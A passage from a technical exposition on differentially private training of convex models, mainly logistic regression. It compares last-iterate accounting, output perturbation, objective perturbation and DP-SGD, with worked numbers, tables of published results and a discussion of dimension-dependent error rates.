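A single shuffle before training keeps the guarantee, but reshuffling before each pass may not, because a record could come last in one pass and first in the next, with almost no noise added in between. Keeping one order is therefore safer when only the final model is released, even though reshuffling looked better when every update was visible.

Ye and Shokri go further and account for the privacy gained from hiding a record's position after a single shuffle. Their bound requires a strongly convex loss. With lambda = 0.01, a learning rate of 4 and sigma = 1, it gives an epsilon of about 3.6, almost regardless of the number of passes. If an attacker sees every update, epsilon is already above 4.1 after one shuffled pass, so keeping the updates secret provides protection that shuffling alone cannot.

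Their bound is certain to be better than ordinary accounting for Poisson subsampling after 1/(lambda·eta) + n/b passes, which is 125 passes with these settings. They also analyze drawing a fresh batch without replacement at each step. That bound levels off too, but at a higher value in their example, and they expect it can be improved.

Bok and colleagues showed the effect on real data. They trained L2-penalized logistic regression on the MNIST digits with fixed-order batches and compared three ways of computing epsilon for the same runs, all at delta = 0.00001.

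| Passes | Ordinary accounting (GDP) | Earlier last-iterate bound (RDP) | New last-iterate bound (GDP) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 91.4% |

Most of the reduction comes from keeping the intermediate models secret, and a smaller part from replacing Rényi divergence with Gaussian differential privacy. An epsilon of 7.6 is still a weak privacy guarantee, and the extra 150 passes improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The settings were not tuned, so the table is better evidence about privacy accounting than about the best achievable accuracy.

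### What voids the guarantee

Publishing a checkpoint, or a log with gradients or weights from intermediate steps, gives the attacker information without the protection of noise added in later steps. Federated learning also usually breaks the assumption that only the final model is released, because the server sends the current model to participants during training, unless those participants are trusted. In all these cases the trainer has to use ordinary accounting.

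The privacy proof covers a model from a step that is fixed in advance or picked at random without looking at the data. If the trainer saves 20 models and publishes the one with the best validation score, the proof no longer applies, even though the attacker sees only one model. It doesn't cover early stopping based on private data for the same reason.

The theorems also don't cover averaging the weights, which the previous section recommended, because the average includes early models directly. Altschuler and Talwar point out that, for fixed-order batches, the average is provably less private than the final model. Instead of averaging, the trainer can lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The fixed-order formula can be adapted to this, but it gives a weaker guarantee because later steps with a lower rate add less noise to the weights and so hide earlier gradients less well.

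The existing proofs don't cover optimizers that adapt the learning rate to past gradients, such as Adam, in which an early gradient affects every later step. Even for plain gradient descent, the proofs don't apply if the learning rate is above the limit of 8.

With three or more classes, clipping can break the contraction. Where clipping takes effect, the clipped gradients at two nearby models can differ in a way that pushes the models slightly apart, and a small L2 penalty may not offset this. Ye and Shokri apply their bound to multiclass logistic regression and state that clipping each record's whole gradient preserves smoothness and strong convexity, but this does not hold in general for more than two classes. Scaling the features and setting C high enough that no gradient needs clipping avoids the problem.

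The plateau requires either a bounded domain or strong convexity. Without either, the privacy loss of a full-batch run grows with √T, as it does under ordinary accounting. The trainer must also choose the domain's radius without looking at the private data.

### Losses that are less smooth or not convex

The hinge loss of support vector machines has a corner where its gradient jumps. Two models on either side of the corner can have very different gradients, so no learning rate satisfies the condition above. Feldman and colleagues solve this by averaging the loss over small random shifts of the weights, which smooths the corner but adds a small error.

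Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, weaken the smoothness condition by allowing the change in the gradient to be proportional to a power of the distance between two models, with an exponent between 0 and 1. This covers a function with slope |x|^(1/3), whose curvature is infinite at zero, but not the hinge loss, whose slope jumps. They also improve the bound for strongly convex losses by tracking how far apart two runs can be. After 1,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 1, replacing one of 50,000 records can move the model by at most 0.04, far less than a domain diameter of 10.

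Convexity is much harder to do without. Suppose that the loss curves downwards around the current weights, so that each step doubles the difference between two models. It also doubles the noise already added. After many steps, a record used once at the beginning still has

mu = √(1 − 1/4)/sigma ≈ 0.87/sigma,

compared with 1/(sigma·√k) for a convex loss. Later noise hides almost nothing, however long the run lasts.

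Non-convex losses can also make the privacy loss grow with every step. For example, one weight could act as a clock that selects a different weight at each step. The target's gradient pushes the selected weight to one side, and the rest of the loss then moves it into the nearer of two deep valleys. If later noise is too weak to move it out, the final model retains a noisy bit about the target from every step. Altschuler and Talwar note that, by simple counterexamples of this general kind, the privacy loss need not plateau without further assumptions.

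Chien and Li prove a plateau for non-convex losses on a bounded domain, and *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) proves one for a modified algorithm. A bounded domain guarantees some limit even without convexity, because the noise in the last step partly hides a gap of D. With the running example's noise, D = 10 and a learning rate of 1, that step alone gives a mu of 5,000. If the loss has the same maximum curvature as the logistic loss but need not be convex, earlier steps can lower this figure only to about 3,750, which is still too large to offer any privacy.

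### Convex approximations of small neural networks

One way to use these guarantees for a more flexible model is to approximate a small neural network with a convex model. A two-layer network with rectified linear units computes a weighted sum of terms max(0, u·x), one for each hidden unit. A unit is on when u·x is positive and off otherwise. Training changes which units are on together with the weights, which makes the loss non-convex.

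The approximation fixes the switches in advance. The trainer draws P random vectors h₁, …, h_P and gives the model a separate weight vector vⱼ for each. The output is the sum of vⱼ·x over all j for which hⱼ·x is positive. This output is linear in the weights, so the logistic loss is convex again. The model is a logistic regression on P copies of the feature vector, with each copy set to zero when its switch is off. Choosing the random vectors uses no privacy budget because they don't depend on the data.

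The expanded feature vector can be √P times as long as the original. Dividing by √P restores the maximum length of 1, and all the conditions above then hold with the same learning rate limit of 8. Ten passes over fixed-order batches with sigma = 1 again give an epsilon of 4.6.

The approximation makes the model larger. With P = 50, the running example has 1,000 weights instead of 20. The theoretical limit on accuracy, R√d/(mu·n), rises from about 0.001 to 0.008 even if the distance R to the best weights stays the same, and the rescaled features may well require larger weights, which would increase R. The approximation is worthwhile only if the extra flexibility lowers the loss by more than the limit rises, which is plausible when the outcome depends on interactions between features that a plain logistic regression misses.

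## Adding noise once: to the finished model or to the objective

With a convex loss, a trainer who releases only the final model can add noise once instead of at every training step. *Output perturbation* runs ordinary SGD and adds noise to the finished weights, in proportion to how far one record could have moved them. *Objective perturbation* adds a random term to the average loss and releases the weights that minimize the result. Both methods work with ordinary optimization software, and for binary logistic regression, objective perturbation can compete with DP-SGD on accuracy.

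### How far one record can move the finished model

Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, shuffle the data, run k passes of ordinary SGD and add noise at the end. To find the sensitivity, compare two runs with the same order and the same initial weights, on datasets that differ in one record. The runs are identical up to the first batch that contains this record. There, the two gradient sums differ by at most 2L, so the step moves the weights at most 2·eta·L/b apart. No step widens a gap that already exists, provided that the learning rate is at most 8, the limit for the logistic loss from the previous section. The record appears once per pass, so after k passes the sensitivity is at most

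Delta = 2·k·L·eta/b.

In the running example, ten passes with eta = 0.1 and b = 500 give a sensitivity of 0.004 for replacing a record. Under zero-out adjacency, the factor of 2 disappears.

For epsilon = 1, the exact condition for Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation of 3.73 times the sensitivity, or 0.015 in each weight. This noise raises the loss very little. Noise with standard deviation s in every weight adds a normally distributed error to each record's score w·x, with standard deviation at most s, and the logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4 in that score. The expected average loss therefore rises by at most s²/8, or 0.00003 here, regardless of the number of features.

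The sensitivity bound holds for every order of the records, so the attacker may know the order and the trainer may reshuffle before each pass. The last-iterate guarantee for fixed-order batches did not cover reshuffling. Averaging the weights within each run does not raise the bound, because the distance between the two averages is at most the average distance between the runs. Averaging over all ten passes lowers the sensitivity from 0.004 to 0.0022, since the two runs' models differ less early in training. However, the intermediate models contain no noise, so a leaked checkpoint has no protection.

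Output perturbation can also achieve delta = 0, which Gaussian noise cannot. Wu and colleagues draw a noise vector κ with density proportional to

exp(−epsilon·|κ|/Delta).

This noise vector has a uniformly random direction and an average length of d·Delta/epsilon. In the example, with 20 features, that is 0.08, compared with about 0.067 for the Gaussian noise, so removing delta increases the average length only slightly. With 1,000 features and the same sensitivity, the average length would be 4, compared with 0.47 for the Gaussian noise.

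*Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) extends the approach to any non-private optimizer and to objectives other than an average, such as the largest loss in the dataset. It uses a formula for Gaussian noise that, unlike the textbook formula, is valid at every epsilon. At epsilon = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.61 times the sensitivity. The exact condition is still the better choice because it requires less noise.

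### Comparison with noise at every step

Ten passes with batches of 500 take T = 1,000 steps, and in general k/b equals T/n. Under zero-out adjacency, the sensitivity is then eta·T/n, and the noise needed for a given mu is

eta·T/(mu·n).

This is exactly the lower limit on the accumulated privacy noise in DP-SGD. DP-SGD reaches that limit only with very large batches, while output perturbation reaches it with batches of any size and without keeping the batches secret.

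But that limit ignores that later gradients correct some of the noise. In DP-SGD, noise from an early step pushes the weights away from the optimum, and later steps push them back. Noise added after the last step stays in the model. The difference is small at eta = 0.1, where training hardly has time to correct the noise or to converge. In the earlier example with uneven features, more than half of the initial error along the 19 flatter directions would remain after ten passes.

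At eta = 4, training converges much better, but the sensitivity is 40 times as high. To match the epsilon of 1.8 that Poisson subsampling gives the running example, output perturbation needs noise of about 0.17 in each weight, which can increase the average loss by as much as 0.004. The privacy noise in DP-SGD increases it by only about 0.0001 at the same learning rate. Output perturbation is therefore most attractive when a few passes with a low learning rate are enough, or when the dataset is so large that even 50 times more loss from noise is negligible.

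### Sensitivity with an L2 penalty

With an L2 penalty, each step shrinks the gap between the two runs by a factor of c = 1 − eta·lambda. Chen, Lee and Kifer (2019), in *Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, give the bound for batches at a constant learning rate. However many passes there are, the sensitivity is at most

2·eta·L/(b·(1 − c^(n/b))).

With lambda = 0.001 and eta = 4, the bound is 0.048, compared with 0.16 after ten passes without a penalty. As eta shrinks, the bound approaches 2L/(lambda·n), or 0.04 in the example. Replacing one record can also move the exact minimizer of the penalized objective by at most 2L/(lambda·n).

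For the decreasing learning rate 1/(lambda·t), Wu and colleagues prove the same bound of 2L/(lambda·n) with one record per step. They also state that batches of b records reduce all their sensitivity bounds by a factor of b. This is correct with a constant learning rate and no penalty, but wrong here. A batch of b records makes the difference from one step b times smaller, but it also leaves b times fewer steps to shrink that difference, so the two effects cancel. The minimum does not depend on the batch size, so no batch size can make a converged run less sensitive than the minimum.

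Their experiments with a penalty divided the noise by the batch size of 50, so they used about a fiftieth of the noise that the proof requires. The accuracies reported for those runs may be too high for the stated epsilon. Their results without a penalty are not affected.

Because the bound with a penalty does not grow with the number of passes, Wu and colleagues suggest training until the loss stops improving. But the proof compares two runs of equal length, and a stopping rule based on the data could end them after different numbers of passes, so it is safer to fix the number in advance.

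### Experiments against noisy SGD

Wu and colleagues compared their output perturbation method with two noisy SGD methods, one published by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate in 2013 and the other by Bassily and colleagues in 2014. Wu and colleagues adapted the 2014 method to run for only a few passes. The datasets included MNIST, reduced to 50 dimensions, a protein dataset with 72,876 training records and a forest cover dataset with 498,010. Output perturbation was the most accurate private method in every test, with up to four times the test accuracy of the others. On the protein data, the 2014 method came very close. On the forest data, output perturbation nearly matched non-private training at an epsilon of about 0.05, while the 2014 method needed an epsilon of 0.4.

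A test on MNIST without a penalty illustrates the sensitivity formula. With epsilon = 4 and one record per step, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20. Raising the batch size to 10 brought accuracy after 20 passes back to 71%, because k/b fell from 20 to 2.

Output perturbation was also easier to add to an existing system. Wu and colleagues added it to Bismarck, a system for running SGD inside a database, with about ten lines of Python. The methods that add noise during training required dozens of lines of C inside the training loop, and they ran two to three times slower with batches of 10. With batches of 500, the difference in speed nearly disappeared.

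The accuracy comparison is out of date because it computed the privacy loss of the 2014 method with strong composition, which the moments accountant and then privacy loss distributions have replaced. As a result, noisy SGD now needs far less noise than it did in these experiments, while the noise for output perturbation has hardly changed.

### A secret order and periodic averaging

Chen and colleagues improved output perturbation in two ways. They shuffle the data once and keep the order secret. With an L2 penalty, a record in the first batch of each pass affects the final model less than one in the last batch, because more steps follow it. If Delta[j] is the sensitivity for a record in batch j, and there are m batches and noise of standard deviation s, the Rényi divergence of order alpha is at most

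(1/(alpha − 1)) · ln(average over j of exp(alpha·(alpha − 1)·Delta[j]²/(2s²))).

At the settings above (lambda = 0.001, eta = 4 and 100 batches), the sensitivity ranges from 0.032 for the first batch to 0.048 for the last, so the noise can fall by at most a third. The actual gain is smaller because the exponential gives most of the weight to the positions with the highest sensitivity.

The other change is to replace the weights with their recent average every few passes and then reset the learning rate to its initial value. Averaging reduces fluctuations around the optimum and lowers the sensitivity. A short program tracks Delta[j] through these operations and gives a tighter result than a closed formula.

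On four datasets of 38,000 to 49,000 records, with lambda = 0.001 and delta = 10⁻⁸, the method matched or outperformed the other private methods, including DP-SGD with the moments accountant. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2017, but DP-SGD was still at a disadvantage because its batches contained only about 200 records, while the new method used 4,000. At a fixed number of passes, such small batches increase DP-SGD's accumulated privacy noise.

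### Adding a random term to the objective

Objective perturbation draws a single noise vector z, with standard deviation sigma in each coordinate, and minimizes

average loss + (lambda/2)|w|² + (z·w)/n.

The last term tilts the objective in a random direction. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni introduced the idea for logistic regression in 2008, before DP-SGD existed. In *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta replaced the original noise, which gave delta = 0, with Gaussian noise. This lowers the error bound by a factor of at least √d. They also extended the method to constraints on the weights and to penalties with corners, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values.

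The privacy proof reads the noise back from the released model. At the minimum, the gradient of the perturbed objective is zero, so

z = −(sum of the records' gradients at w) − n·lambda·w.

For a given dataset, each possible output w therefore corresponds to exactly one z. The probability density of w is the density of that z multiplied by the determinant of the matrix describing how z changes with w. Up to sign, this matrix is the total curvature of the loss and the penalty.

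Now take two datasets, one with an extra record, and compare the densities of the same output w. Their ratio has two factors.

The first comes from the noise. The two values of z differ by the extra record's gradient at w, which has length at most 1. This resembles the Gaussian mechanism for a sum with sensitivity 1.

The second comes from the determinants. The extra record adds the matrix s(m)(1 − s(m)) x xᵀ to the total curvature, where m is the record's margin. In every direction, the existing curvature is at least n·lambda, so the determinant grows by a factor of at most

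1 + 1/(4·n·lambda).

With lambda = 0.001, n·lambda is 50 and the factor is 1.005. The determinants therefore add only 0.005 to epsilon.

### Why linear models avoid the dimension

For the logistic loss, neither factor contains the number of features. The loss depends on the weights only through w·x, so a record's curvature matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue. If one record could add curvature in all 20 directions, the bound on the determinant ratio would be the 20th power of the factor above.

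The noise factor depends on the same property, a dependence that researchers overlooked for about a decade. The record's gradient depends on the released weights, which depend on the noise z. For a general convex loss, the gradient could therefore point in the direction of z, and the logarithm of the density ratio would then depend on the full length of z, typically sigma·√d. A logistic gradient always points along x or directly against it, so only z·x matters, and its standard deviation is at most sigma in any dimension.

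Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023) found and repaired this gap in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*. The size and sign of the gradient can still depend on z, so their proof uses the absolute value of z·x, which doubles delta. The result is nearly as good as the Gaussian mechanism's. In the running example, epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001 require a sigma of about 3.9 under add/remove adjacency, compared with 3.73 for releasing a single sum. Kifer and colleagues' formula gives 10.1.

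A better proof could not reduce sigma much further. Redberg and colleagues show that objective perturbation is exactly the Gaussian mechanism when the loss is linear in w, so sigma could never fall below 3.73.

### Less damage than noise on the output

Strong convexity limits the damage from the random tilt. The penalized loss rises by at most

d·sigma²/(2·n²·lambda)

on average, which is 0.00006 for lambda = 0.001 and sigma = 3.9. Adding noise to the exact minimum of the same objective costs up to 0.0007 at the same epsilon, more than ten times as much.

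The tilt moves the minimum far only in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the move raises the loss only a little. Output noise is equally large in every direction, and it must be large enough for the flattest loss the penalty permits. In a related result, Kifer and colleagues prove that the error of objective perturbation is lower than in the worst case by roughly a factor of √d if the loss is strongly curved around its minimum.

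The penalty also reduces accuracy. If the best weights have length 5, lambda = 0.001 can add up to 0.0125 to the loss, far more than the noise adds. A lambda of about 0.00007 balances the two bounds, which then total roughly 0.002. The limit for DP-SGD with many steps, R√d/(mu·n), is 0.0017 at the same epsilon. In theory, neither method is clearly more accurate on this dataset.

### Why the proof needs an exact minimum

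Practical solvers stop before they reach the exact minimum, so the gradient at the released weights is not quite zero and the formula that recovers z no longer holds. The remaining gradient depends on the data and on how the solver works, so it might reveal information that the original proof does not account for.

*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) gives an example in which all privacy disappears. Suppose the loss is linear in w and the solver starts from a positive multiple of the noise z instead of zero. After N steps of gradient descent, the weights are a mixture of the starting point and the perturbed minimum, which contain the noise with opposite signs. For any N, there is a permissible learning rate at which the noise cancels exactly, so the solver releases a noiseless function of the data. Nobody would choose this starting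 point by accident, but the example shows that weights on the way to a private minimum are not necessarily private.

The usual solution is *approximate minima perturbation*, which Iyengar, Near and colleagues proposed in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*. The solver runs until the gradient's norm is below a chosen tolerance, and the trainer then adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights. Redberg and colleagues analyze this as two releases, one of the exact minimum, which objective perturbation protects, and one of the difference between the solver's result and that minimum, which the added Gaussian noise protects.

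In the running example with lambda = 0.001, suppose the solver stops when the gradient of the whole sum has length at most 0.01. Strong convexity then puts the result within 0.01/50 = 0.0002 of the exact minimum, so the difference between the two can change by at most 0.0004 from one dataset to another. Adding noise of 0.01 to each weight makes releasing this difference 0.04-GDP and raises the average loss by only about 0.00001. The tolerance corresponds to an average gradient of 0.0000002, which a good solver can reach with 20 features.

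Any solver works, because the guarantee depends only on the final gradient. The trainer can try several learning rates or algorithms on the same perturbed objective without using more privacy budget. The trainer can also clip gradients when the features have no natural bound, because the clipped logistic loss is still convex and smooth.

### Releasing a finite run of gradient descent

In October 2026, Watkins and Arora removed the need for the second noise vector. They run ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed objective for a number of steps chosen in advance, starting from a fixed, public point, and release the final weights as they are.

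Their proof shows that, after enough steps, different values of z still lead to different final weights. Each output then corresponds to one z, as it does at the exact minimum, so the densities can again be compared. The proof is difficult because the curvature changes along the path, which makes the effect of z on the final weights a sum of products of many different matrices. Watkins and Arora compare this sum with a simpler calculation that uses the curvature at the final weights throughout, and the error of this approximation shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. The argument covers only values of z within a large ball, and the small probability of a z outside it becomes part of delta.

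In the paper's example, with a million records, 10,000 features and lambda = 0.01, the main theorem requires 1,319 steps for epsilon = 1 and delta = 10⁻⁷. A more detailed version reduces this to 519. With probability 0.99 over the sample, the expected penalized loss on new data is at most 0.059 above the best achievable. The perturbation accounts for 0.0001 of this bound, and the rest is ordinary finite-sample error.

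The running example takes longer because its penalty is weaker. With lambda = 0.001, epsilon = 1 and noise of about 4.1 times the sensitivity, the main theorem requires about 14,700 full-batch steps, or more than 700 million gradient evaluations. That is feasible with 20 features but wasteful, since a second-order solver can reach the minimum in far fewer steps. Approximate minima perturbation allows such a solver, and its extra noise has almost no effect here. For now, the new result matters more for theory, although it also suits a trainer who wants the simplest code. The result requires the second derivative of the loss to change at a bounded rate, which is true of the logistic loss but not of the Huber version of the support vector machine.

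### Accuracy against DP-SGD, with and without a charge for tuning

Redberg and colleagues compared approximate minima perturbation with DP-SGD for binary logistic regression. DP-SGD used the Adam optimizer and made 60 passes over the data with an average batch size of 256. They tuned its learning rate in two ways. In the first, they tried ten learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹ and reported the best result without counting the privacy loss of the search. In the second, they tried a random number of learning rates, about 15 on average, and counted the privacy loss of choosing the best one. They also tried ten learning rates for approximate minima perturbation, but this added no privacy loss because the learning rates affected only the solver.

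The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials on Adult, a census dataset, and on a low-dimensional synthetic dataset, with delta = 0.00001.

| Dataset | epsilon | DP-SGD, tuning not charged | Approximate minima perturbation | DP-SGD, tuning charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
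| Synthetic | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Synthetic | 8 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Approximate minima perturbation beats DP-SGD in all six rows when tuning counts against the privacy budget, but loses in all six when it doesn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of counting tuning than about the best place to add noise. That effect is large at epsilon = 0.1 and almost disappears at epsilon = 8.

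A trainer can avoid much of the privacy loss from tuning. For logistic regression with scaled features, the known curvature already narrows the choice of learning rate, so the search need not span seven orders of magnitude, as it might if nothing were known. DP-SGD with a sensible fixed rate might come close to the results that don't count tuning against the privacy budget. Redberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they used Rényi accounting for both methods because the tightest analysis of private tuning requires it. Accounting with privacy loss distributions would have allowed DP-SGD to use somewhat less noise.

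Redberg and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons disagree about which method is more accurate. Iyengar and colleagues tested logistic regression and Huber support vector machines on 13 datasets, and their results favored objective perturbation, while results from other studies favored DP-SGD. Differences in how the studies handled tuning probably explain part of the disagreement.

### Choosing a method

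Software support is often the deciding factor. DP-SGD has by far the best support, with Opacus for PyTorch and JAX-Privacy for JAX. TensorFlow offers private versions of its standard optimizers, and the JAX library Optax includes a DP-SGD optimizer that takes the clipping norm and noise multiplier as inputs. Methods that add noise once need only a normal solver and a few extra lines of code, but the trainer has to get the sensitivity right without help from a library. Mistakes are easy to make, as the error in Wu and colleagues' batch-size rule shows.

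| Method | Data size | Features | Loss | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation with an approximate minimum | Fits in memory | Few compared with the number of records | Smooth losses of binary linear models, with an L2 penalty | Any accurate solver |
| Gradient descent on the perturbed objective | Small enough for thousands of full passes | As above | Logistic loss with an L2 penalty | A short program for full-batch gradient descent |
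| Permuted SGD with output noise | Millions of records, few passes | Any number with Gaussian noise, few if delta must be 0 | Smooth convex losses with bounded gradients | Existing SGD systems, including those in databases |
| Exact minimum with output noise | Large enough that n·lambda is in the hundreds or more | As above | Convex losses with bounded gradients and a strong L2 penalty, including the hinge loss | Any accurate solver |
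| DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling | Any size that allows random access | Any number, if there are enough records | Almost any, including losses for several classes | Opacus, JAX-Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, Optax |

Second-order methods can also be made private. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues do this for a version of Newton's method and design a practical algorithm for unconstrained logistic regression. These methods can save many steps when features have very different scales.

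For the running example, approximate minima perturbation is the best choice if the trainer wants to publish one binary model, because it needs no batch sampling and tuning the solver uses no privacy budget. DP-SGD is better if the project may later need several classes or release intermediate models. If there are millions of records and time for only one or two passes, permuted SGD with output noise is simpler than either, and the extra noise hardly matters.

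## Where the loss of accuracy is largest

Private training loses the most accuracy when the data contain few records per feature. The running example has 2,500 records per feature, and at epsilon = 1 the loss is hard to detect. With as many features as records, privacy noise can ruin the model. For the same reason, a small group within a dataset can lose a lot of accuracy while average accuracy hardly changes.

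### The best possible rates

Bassily and colleagues worked out how low the excess risk on the training data can be in the worst case. For convex losses with gradients of length at most 1 and weights confined to a set of diameter 1, the best rate is

√d/(n·epsilon),

leaving out constants and logarithms. For other problems, the rate is multiplied by the Lipschitz constant and the diameter.

Noisy SGD achieves this rate, and the limit R√d/(mu·n) from the section on batch size is one version of it. Over a long run, the privacy noise adds an error of about 1/(mu·n) to each coordinate of the average gradient, which gives an error vector of length about √d/(mu·n). If the loss has no curvature to correct that error, moving a distance R in the error's direction increases the loss by R√d/(mu·n).

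Strong convexity improves the rate to d/(n·epsilon)², the square of the previous one. As with the random tilt in objective perturbation, a gradient error of length e raises the loss under strong convexity by at most e²/(2·lambda), where lambda is the lowest curvature. The upper bound contains a factor of 1/lambda that is missing from the lower bound, so the two agree only when lambda is not small, and in logistic regression lambda is usually small.

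Requiring delta = 0 raises the rate for convex losses from √d/(n·epsilon) to d/(n·epsilon).

### Why no algorithm can do better

The lower bound uses a very simple problem. Every coordinate of a record x is 1/√d or −1/√d, the loss is −w·x, and w must stay in a ball of radius 1. The best choice, w*, is the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the average record. For any other w in the ball, the excess risk is at least

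½ · |average record| · |w − w*|².

If a private algorithm's output w were always close to w*, multiplying w by the length of the average record would give an accurate estimate of that average. But earlier work showed that no (epsilon, delta)-private algorithm with delta well below 1/n can always estimate such an average with error much smaller than √d/(n·epsilon). Bassily and colleagues use datasets whose average record has about this length. On some of them, w must be at least a constant distance from w*, so the excess risk is at least a constant times √d/(n·epsilon).

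A membership test shows roughly why the average is hard to release. Suppose an attacker knows every other record, subtracts their contribution from the released average, and takes the inner product of the remainder with the target's record. This product is centered on 1/n if the target is in the data and on 0 otherwise. An error of length e in a random direction makes the product fluctuate by about e/√d. If e is much smaller than √d/n, the two cases are easy to tell apart, and epsilon cannot be 1. The full proof also has to cover errors that are not random.

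Because the logistic loss is curved, privacy noise often raises it by far less than the worst-case limit. If the features in the running example spread evenly over all 20 directions, the average loss near w = 0 has a curvature of 1/80 in each direction. A gradient error of 1/(mu·n) per coordinate then raises the loss by about 0.000005 at epsilon = 1, compared with a worst-case limit of 0.0017 for R = 5.

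### When privacy costs more than sampling

A model also has to work on new records, and a finite sample causes some error even without privacy. Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Thakurta found the optimal rate for this case in 2019. Watkins and Arora give it as

1/√n + √d/(epsilon·n),

again up to logarithms. For smooth losses, two results from earlier sections are enough to derive it. Replacing one record moves the final model by at most 2·eta·T/n on average, so the loss on new records exceeds the loss on the training records by at most that amount. Adding this to the bound on the training loss, and writing S for eta·T, gives

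R²/(2S) + 2S/n + S·d/(2·(mu·n)²)

for a long run with a low learning rate. The best S brings the total to

R·√(4/n + d/(mu·n)²).

The first term under the root comes from sampling and the second from privacy. The table below omits R and the constants but keeps the factor √ln(1/delta) in the privacy term, with delta = 0.00001.

| Records | Features | epsilon | Sampling term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
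| 50,000 | 20 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0003 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0030 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0048 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.11 |

Setting √(d·ln(1/delta))/(n·epsilon) equal to 1/√n shows where privacy becomes the larger cost:

d ≈ n·epsilon²/ln(1/delta).

With epsilon = 1, this is about 4,300 features for 50,000 records and 87 for 1,000 records. The number is proportional to the square of epsilon, so lowering epsilon to 0.1 reduces the 4,300 to 43.

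Both terms are worst cases. On data that a logistic model fits well, the sampling error is closer to d/(2n), or 0.0002 in the running example. If the features are also spread evenly over all directions, the error from the privacy noise is about 2d²/(mu·n)². The two errors are equal when d = mu²·n/4, or roughly 900 features for 50,000 records and epsilon = 1. This threshold is lower than in the worst case, but it still grows in proportion to n and falls steeply as epsilon shrinks.

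### When many features do little harm

The loss of accuracy can be smaller than the number of columns suggests. If 1,000 columns are all linear combinations of 20 underlying measurements, every feature vector lies in a 20-dimensional subspace, and noise in the other 980 directions doesn't change w·x for any such record. In the 2020 paper where they derived the clipped loss, Song and colleagues also proved that for linear models with no limit on the weights, the square root of the features' rank can replace √d in the rate.

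With an L2 penalty, the bound need not depend even on the rank. Bassily and colleagues credit Jain and Thakurta with bounds of this kind that don't contain d. Output perturbation shows how this is possible. Zeroing out one record moves the exact minimizer by at most 1/(lambda·n), so the noise in each weight has standard deviation 1/(lambda·mu·n). As the previous section showed, that noise raises the loss by at most an eighth of its variance, regardless of d. The penalty adds at most lambda·R²/2 to the loss.

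With n = 50,000, epsilon = 1, R = 5 and lambda = 0.0005, the two losses of accuracy total about 0.009. The worst-case limit for DP-SGD exceeds this total with more than about 600 features.

These results hold only if the weights are unconstrained. With a million features, the noise vector in this example has a length of about 150, thirty times that of the best weights, but it shifts each record's score by only about 0.15. Projecting the noisy weights onto a ball of radius 5 would shrink the useful part to about 3% of its size. The lower bound above does not contradict these results because it applies only to algorithms that keep w inside the ball.

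In practice, R may grow with the number of columns. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 makes its entries smaller as columns are added, so the weights may have to be larger to make the same predictions.

### As many features as records

When d is close to n, error rates stated without constants give almost no information about accuracy. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, point out that a standard sample-size bound for private linear regression then guarantees no better accuracy than setting all weights to zero. Theory developed for small d fails here even without privacy. They cite findings that logistic regression can give biased weights with five or ten records per feature, and that its loss usually has no minimum above a certain ratio of d to n.

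Dwork and colleagues therefore calculate the error exactly, constants included, as d and n grow in proportion. Their clearest formula is for linear regression with objective perturbation, where the random tilt has standard deviation nu in each coordinate. Let r = d/n, and let v be the variance of the random error in the outcomes. As the loss approaches the ordinary squared error and the penalty approaches zero, the average squared error in the weights becomes

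v·r/(1 − r) + nu²·r²/(1 − r)³ for r below 1.

| Features per record, r | Ordinary error, as a multiple of v | Error from privacy noise, as a multiple of nu² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 810 |

Going from r = 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the ordinary error by 9 and the privacy error by about 400. The tilt moves the weights furthest in the directions where the loss is flattest, and as d approaches n, the loss becomes almost flat in some directions. Above r = 1, it is completely flat in some directions, and without a penalty any amount of noise makes the error infinite. With many features, the penalty must therefore be larger than the privacy proof requires.

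Without noise, training error falls steadily to zero as d approaches n, but adding noise produces a peak at d = n.

The simulations in the paper match its formulas closely, but they use too little noise to show how much accuracy is lost under meaningful privacy. One record can change the gradient sum by up to 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so mu is at least 50. Dwork and colleagues also find settings in which output perturbation has lower average error than objective perturbation, the reverse of what worst-case bounds suggest.

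Lin and colleagues provide the corresponding result for one pass of noisy SGD on least squares. Their equations have a simple solution when the features vary equally in all directions, there is no penalty and the learning rate is a constant g/d. If the privacy noise in each gradient coordinate has standard deviation s, the excess loss after n records is

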